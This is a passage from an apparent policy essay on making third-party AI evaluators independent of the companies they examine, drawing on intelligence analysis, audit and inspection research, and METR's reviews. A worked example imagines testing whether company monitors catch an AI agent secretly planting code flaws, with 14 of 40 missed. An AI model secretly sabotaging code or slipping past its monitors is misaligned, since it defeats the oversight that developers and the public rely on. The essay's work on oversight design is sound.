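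Licensing lets a government exclude incompetent or dishonest evaluators, but it doesn't remove their incentive to please clients. Gujarat's regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors, but false reports were still common while plants chose and paid their own auditors. If companies can choose among licensed verifiers, a lenient one may win the most work unless someone re-checks the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A licensed verifier's approval might reassure customers and judges even if the verifier had tested very little.

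The companies say they want legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the two California bills, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would prefer a federal requirement. Anthropic had earlier supported transparency bills such as SB 315 in Illinois. But The Decoder reports, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that Amodei later decided transparency was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. In November he set out principles for legislation in a second essay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads them as a minimum and says Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would override state laws.

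This support is some evidence that the companies would accept compulsory evaluation, but they have an interest in its details. A company may want every competitor to face the same tests and still want to choose its own tester. A law could also require only tests of finished models, without access to internal messages or staff, which would give evaluators less than Anthropic has already given METR.

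California may also get information from OpenAI through a lawsuit it filed against the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes forward, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records and make its staff testify. OpenAI could object to particular requests, but a judge would decide. However, the state could not test models as METR does, and it would get the records only long after the incidents.

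## Which arrangements protect both access and independence?

Kent's compromise freed analysts from a policymaking boss but not from shared beliefs. Most other remedies are also partial. Each removes a particular tie, such as pay or friendship, but also reduces access.

### Competing advisers

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed using advisers' biases instead of trying to remove them. Government departments already argue about policy, and he wanted presidents to turn these arguments into a balanced debate with a capable advocate for every serious option. All the advisers keep their access to the president, but none is his only source. An adviser who slants a report therefore risks having a rival correct it in front of the president.

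Suppose a president is deciding whether to send troops abroad. The Defense Department wants to send them and the State Department wants to negotiate. A neutral "custodian", usually the national security adviser, makes sure both departments have the same intelligence and enough staff to prepare their cases. If nobody is arguing for staying out altogether, he finds someone who will. He keeps his own opinion to himself, and the president decides after hearing the debate.

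It matters that the president decides. In the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George discusses an experiment in which Joseph Bower set up 58 mock investment committees of three business students each. Conflicting interests could keep a committee from agreeing, but these committees had no leader and had to decide by majority or unanimous vote. George thought a leader who made the choice himself might get the benefits of conflict without the deadlock.

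Multiple advocacy requires a lot of time and effort from a president. He has to sit through arguments he may find tedious, help the weaker departments make their case, and watch for signs that the debate has become a sham. George acknowledged that crises put the most strain on the system, although that is when a president most needs a balanced debate.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George defined the custodian's job carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the power to do it. Robert Cutler, who ran the process for Eisenhower, seems to have had far less influence than the job would require. A custodian's power would have to come from the president's confidence in him, which he may find hard to earn if he never gives the president an opinion.

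Destler also thought that open debate creates problems for presidents. He quotes Theodore Sorensen, an aide to Kennedy, who observed that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers. Presidents are therefore slow to overrule a Cabinet member who has staked his prestige on a proposal. Even after a fair debate, departments may not carry out the decision as the president intended.

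George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, cited cases where he thought multiple advocacy had helped, including the Cuban missile crisis and Eisenhower's 1954 decision on Indochina. He chose these cases himself, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four decisions by the Carter administration, which came close to George's model in its first two years. The method did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. The custodian could then improve the debate by joining it, which George's rules forbid. The system broke down when the custodian stopped letting information flow freely among the advisers.

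*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed three decades of research and concluded that these practices had helped leaders discover avoidable errors, but that leaders had used them too unevenly to make the whole system easy to evaluate.

Iraq shows the limitation Moens described. A custodian in 2002 could have made the CIA and the Energy Department argue about the aluminium tubes in front of the president, but would have struggled to find anyone to argue that Iraq had no banned weapons, because almost nobody in the agencies believed that.

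### Assigned and sincere dissent

If a leader's advisers all agree, he can order one of them to disagree. This devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view because that is her job, so in principle she can do it without seeming disloyal.

Experiments suggest that devil's advocacy is better than having no dissent. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students analyse a company's problems. Groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed the work more.

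In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member had openly been assigned to play devil's advocate. The group either knew that the advocate believed her own argument, knew that she didn't, or didn't know what she thought. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than assigned dissent in all three cases. In a related experiment, assigned dissent led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

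A likely reason is that people don't have to wonder why a devil's advocate disagrees with them. They may ask what a respected colleague has noticed if she says the plan will fail, but if she is only playing a part, they can answer her points and feel they have considered the other side. But these were small groups with little at stake, and none of the dissenters were risking their careers. In a real office, an assigned role may protect people who would otherwise say nothing, a benefit the experiments did not measure.

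A leader can also turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam, but President Johnson's circle treated him as its devil's advocate. Alexander George's article cites James Thomson, a former official, on how the administration "domesticated" its doubters in this way. After Ball spoke, everyone felt that they had heard the case against the war, and the escalation continued.

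After Israel's military intelligence service failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, it set up a small, permanent review unit to act as devil's advocate and challenge the service's own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced and respected officers staffed the unit. They could write papers contradicting the main analysts and send them directly to the head of the service and to the country's leaders. In principle, this solves several of the problems that silence advisers, because the unit's officers have access and are supposed to disagree.

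The unit did not prevent a second surprise, the Hamas attack from Gaza in October 2023. The army's inquiry later found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. According to Israeli press reports, the unit had warned in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might start a confrontation. The reported warning was of a general escalation, not an invasion. If the reports are accurate, the unit did at least part of its job, but its readers did not act on the warning. An official who receives contrary papers every month, on every subject, may stop noticing them, much as Kent thought policymakers became hardened to warnings.

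A sincere dissenter had no more success. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured invasion plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Her warning was specific, but nobody had to answer it. A review unit might do more good if commanders had to reply in writing to its most serious warnings and say what evidence would change their minds.

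### Written standards and an ombudsman

After the Iraq failure, the US intelligence agencies adopted common rules for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. Its more specific rules address several mistakes in the 2002 estimate. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty consistently. "Likely", for example, means a probability of 55% to 80%. The directive also requires analysis to be timely and relevant to its readers, so it doesn't protect analysts by keeping them away from policymakers.

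An analyst can cite the rules when a manager wants to drop a caveat, but people disagree about whether a report meets them. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use criteria based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters were much more reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each report. A single reviewer who wants to stop an unwelcome report can therefore probably find a rule that it seems to break.

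An ombudsman hears complaints that someone has distorted the analysis. Gates created the post at the CIA in 1992, after his difficult confirmation hearings, and another ombudsman now covers all the intelligence agencies. In January 2021 the holder of that second post, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate on how the agencies had analysed foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had toned down or delayed some analysis of Russia. He also found that some analysts were reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disliked the administration's China policy and did not want to support it.

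This is good evidence that an ombudsman can recognise distortion in both directions. Complaints about pressure from above would not have revealed the problem with the China analysis. But his report came two months after the election, too late to help voters or the officials who had to respond to the interference.

An ombudsman also depends on people coming forward and on a director who wants to hear from him. The directive and the ombudsman were both in place in 2025 when Gabbard dismissed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council, but neither gave those officials job protection.

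### Short tours in policy offices

Analysts can also work more closely with policymakers for a limited time. Davis describes a long tradition of CIA analysts spending a year or two in a policy office, doing its normal work and learning what it needs from intelligence. He suggests adding tours of a week or even a day, for example when officials are drafting a policy and need an expert.

An analyst who spends a year in a policy office still gets her pay and promotions from her own agency, so she depends less on the officials she is helping. If a team of 20 sends a different analyst each year, a quarter of the team will have worked in a policy office after five years, with 19 analysts still at their own desks at any time.

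Davis accepts an analyst's tour in a policy office on the condition that nobody presents her work there as an intelligence assessment. This protects readers during her tour but not after it. When she returns, she may have to judge whether a policy she helped to write is working, which is part of what Kent feared about analysts who "go downtown". Her managers should give that job to someone else for a while. The arrangement also fails if she hopes the policy office will hire her. Davis cites tradition and experience in support of such tours, but nobody seems to have compared the later work of analysts who went on them with that of analysts who didn't.

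### Fixed terms and outside pay for examiners

A fixed term can mean that an examiner must leave by a certain date, that nobody can remove her before then, or both. The head of GAO, which studied the resident nuclear inspectors, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. He has time to learn the job and no reason to please anyone in the hope of being reappointed. But these rules also make a poor choice hard to correct.

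The audit and inspection studies suggest that newcomers miss things, so it is better to replace a team gradually than all at once. If two members of a six-person team leave each year, nobody stays longer than three years and four people always have at least a year's experience. But fixed terms do nothing about an examiner who hopes to work for the company afterwards, unless a cooling-off rule makes the examiner wait before taking a job there.

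The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for having a third party choose and pay examiners, although it tested these changes together with re-checks. In AI, Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

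But the fund itself would depend on the companies. If four companies contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a quarter of its income, and its managers may avoid assigning the harshest assessors. A compulsory levy would solve this. US law already makes listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

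Donations are an alternative for the few evaluators who can attract them. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That should let it survive financially if it loses any company's goodwill, but donors can't give it access to an unreleased model.

### A legal right of entry

An examiner with a legal right of entry doesn't need the company's goodwill to get in. There is good evidence that compulsory inspections change behaviour. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more.

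But a company can let inspectors in, as the law requires, and still hide hazards from them. US mine inspectors may enter without a warrant, and the law forbids anyone to warn a mine that they are coming. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, investigators found that guards had used the radio to alert people underground when inspectors arrived. The company had also recorded some hazards only in its own production books, not in the safety records that inspectors read.

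An AI developer could hide evidence faster than a mine operator can, because deleting a file takes less time than clearing dust from a tunnel. A right of entry would therefore need rules on preserving records, protection for staff who talk to examiners, and examiners who can understand what they find. The right of entry does nothing to make examiners forceful, as the New York Fed's supervisors showed.

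### Public notice of redactions

When a company removes something from a report, the evaluator can at least tell readers about the removal. American courts apply a stricter version of this practice to government secrets. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973, an agency that refuses to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act can expect a judge to ask for a list of what it is withholding, with a legal reason for each item. The judge can also read the documents privately, but judges tend to defer to agencies on national security.

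AI evaluators have begun to give their own forms of notice. The fullest example is METR's table of the evidence missing from its November report on Anthropic. In May, when Anthropic planned to revise part of a risk report that METR had criticised, METR published both its original review and an updated one. An appendix listed the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed during its discussions with the company.

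Giving notice of redactions is a small burden on the company and doesn't reduce the evaluator's access, but readers may not know what to do with the information. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the researchers disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. The experiment was about disclosing payments, not redactions, but readers may have the same trouble judging how much a missing page matters. They need the evaluator to tell them which conclusions depend on it.

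Notice fails completely if the company controls its wording or can forbid it, as OpenAI could in its summer pilot. It also depends on the evaluator being candid, even though they may want to be invited back.

### A second team outside the company

Reviewers from another organisation could check whether the evaluators inside a company have become too friendly with it. The embedded evaluators would do the investigation, and the reviewers would read their evidence and draft. The reviewers would have no regular contact with the company's staff, so they would have less reason to spare anyone's feelings.

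Suppose the embedded team records 40 serious observations and describes four of them too gently. If the reviewers check ten observations at random against the underlying evidence, they have a 70% chance of including at least one of those four. If they check 20, the chance is 95%. The embedded team knows these odds while it is writing, and that knowledge may do more good than the check itself.

Nobody appears to have tried exactly this with an AI company. The nearest precedent is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR could compare that team's informed criticism with its own, but the team worked for Anthropic.

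Financial auditing provides better evidence. Some countries used to bar the US accounting board from inspecting local auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that allowed inspections may differ from the others in ways he could not measure, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment.

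The second team's main weakness is that it sees only what the first team recorded. If the embedded evaluators never thought to ask about a training run, it won't be in their notes. Reviewers from the same small field may also overlook the same things as the evaluators, so at least one should come from another profession, such as nuclear inspection or financial auditing.

Companies may also object that more reviewers create more chances for leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The second team could reduce this risk by reading the evidence on the company's premises and taking nothing away.

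New techniques may also let outsiders run tests without holding any secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. Both sides first approved the code. AVERI's encrypted questions and the model then went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI never held the model, and Google could not prepare it for the questions. The trial solved a problem of access, but the public did not learn from it how safe Gemini is, because AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score.

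### A worked design

Nobody has tried the following illustrative design as a whole. In it, the public wants to know whether an AI company's monitoring would catch an AI agent secretly inserting flaws into the company's code. Six embedded evaluators work on the question for 12 weeks. Three reviewers from another organisation then spend three weeks checking the evaluators' work, which adds one-eighth to the staff time.

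| Task | Arrangement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A common fund picks both organisations at random from a list of qualified ones; the company can object to individuals only on stated security grounds | The company chooses a lenient evaluator |
| Paying | The fund pays fixed fees and buys the computing power; companies commit their contributions two years ahead | Evaluators fear losing the next contract or feel grateful for free tokens |
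| Seeing | Embedded evaluators search internal systems themselves and talk to staff privately; reviewers read their evidence on site | The company selects the evidence, or staff are afraid to talk |
| Writing | The embedded team writes the report, and the reviewers publish a separate opinion; the company can correct facts | Friendship or shared assumptions soften the findings |
| Redacting | The company has ten working days to request cuts in listed categories; each cut leaves a visible mark and a note on how much it matters | The company hides or delays bad news |
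| Appealing | A referee whom neither side employs, helped by a technical expert, rules on disputed cuts | The company uses a broad category to remove an embarrassing finding |

Suppose the embedded team plants 40 flaws and the company's monitors miss 14. After 12 weeks of working with the engineers, the team writes that monitoring is "generally sound, with some gaps". The reviewers find the 14 misses in the test log and ask why they aren't in the summary. The team replies that most of them were easy to fix. The team can keep its wording, but the reviewers include the 35% miss rate in their opinion.

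The company then asks to remove the figure because it would encourage attackers. Such disputes are hard to avoid. What AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, a person familiar with such dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Here the referee lets the company withhold the description of the 14 flaws for 90 days while it repairs the monitors. The figure stays in the report because an attacker could do little with it.

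The design has its own weaknesses. The fund is only as independent as the people who run it. The referee has to be someone both sides trust with secrets, and few such people know much about AI. Random selection may send a team that is good at testing biological knowledge to examine computer monitoring, so the fund would need a separate list of teams for each subject.

### If the company says no

The most serious objection to strict terms is that a company can refuse them, so evaluators who insist on every term in the table may have no companies to evaluate.

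Suppose four of the five leading companies would accept loose terms but only two would accept strict ones. If the public learns twice as much from each report produced under strict terms, it learns the same total either way. The two companies that accept strict terms are also likely to have the least to hide, so strict terms could leave the most worrying companies unexamined.

This calculation leaves out a drawback of loose terms. A company that has passed a weak evaluation can tell customers and legislators that outsiders have checked it, which makes it less likely that anyone will demand a better one. Public promises don't necessarily give evaluators more bargaining power. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

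Without any new law, evaluators could discourage companies from refusing the minimum terms in their open letter by publishing a list of those that accept. A company could still refuse, but it could no longer do so quietly, as it could with METR's Frontier Risk Report. This works only if evaluators all hold to those terms.

Evaluators could also concede some terms before others. A narrow evaluation can still be trustworthy if the report lists the questions it left out, and a company with real security concerns can delay publication of particular details. Hidden redactions do more damage because they make readers doubt the whole report. An evaluator who has to choose should therefore choose a narrower question with the right to disclose every cut over wide access without that right.
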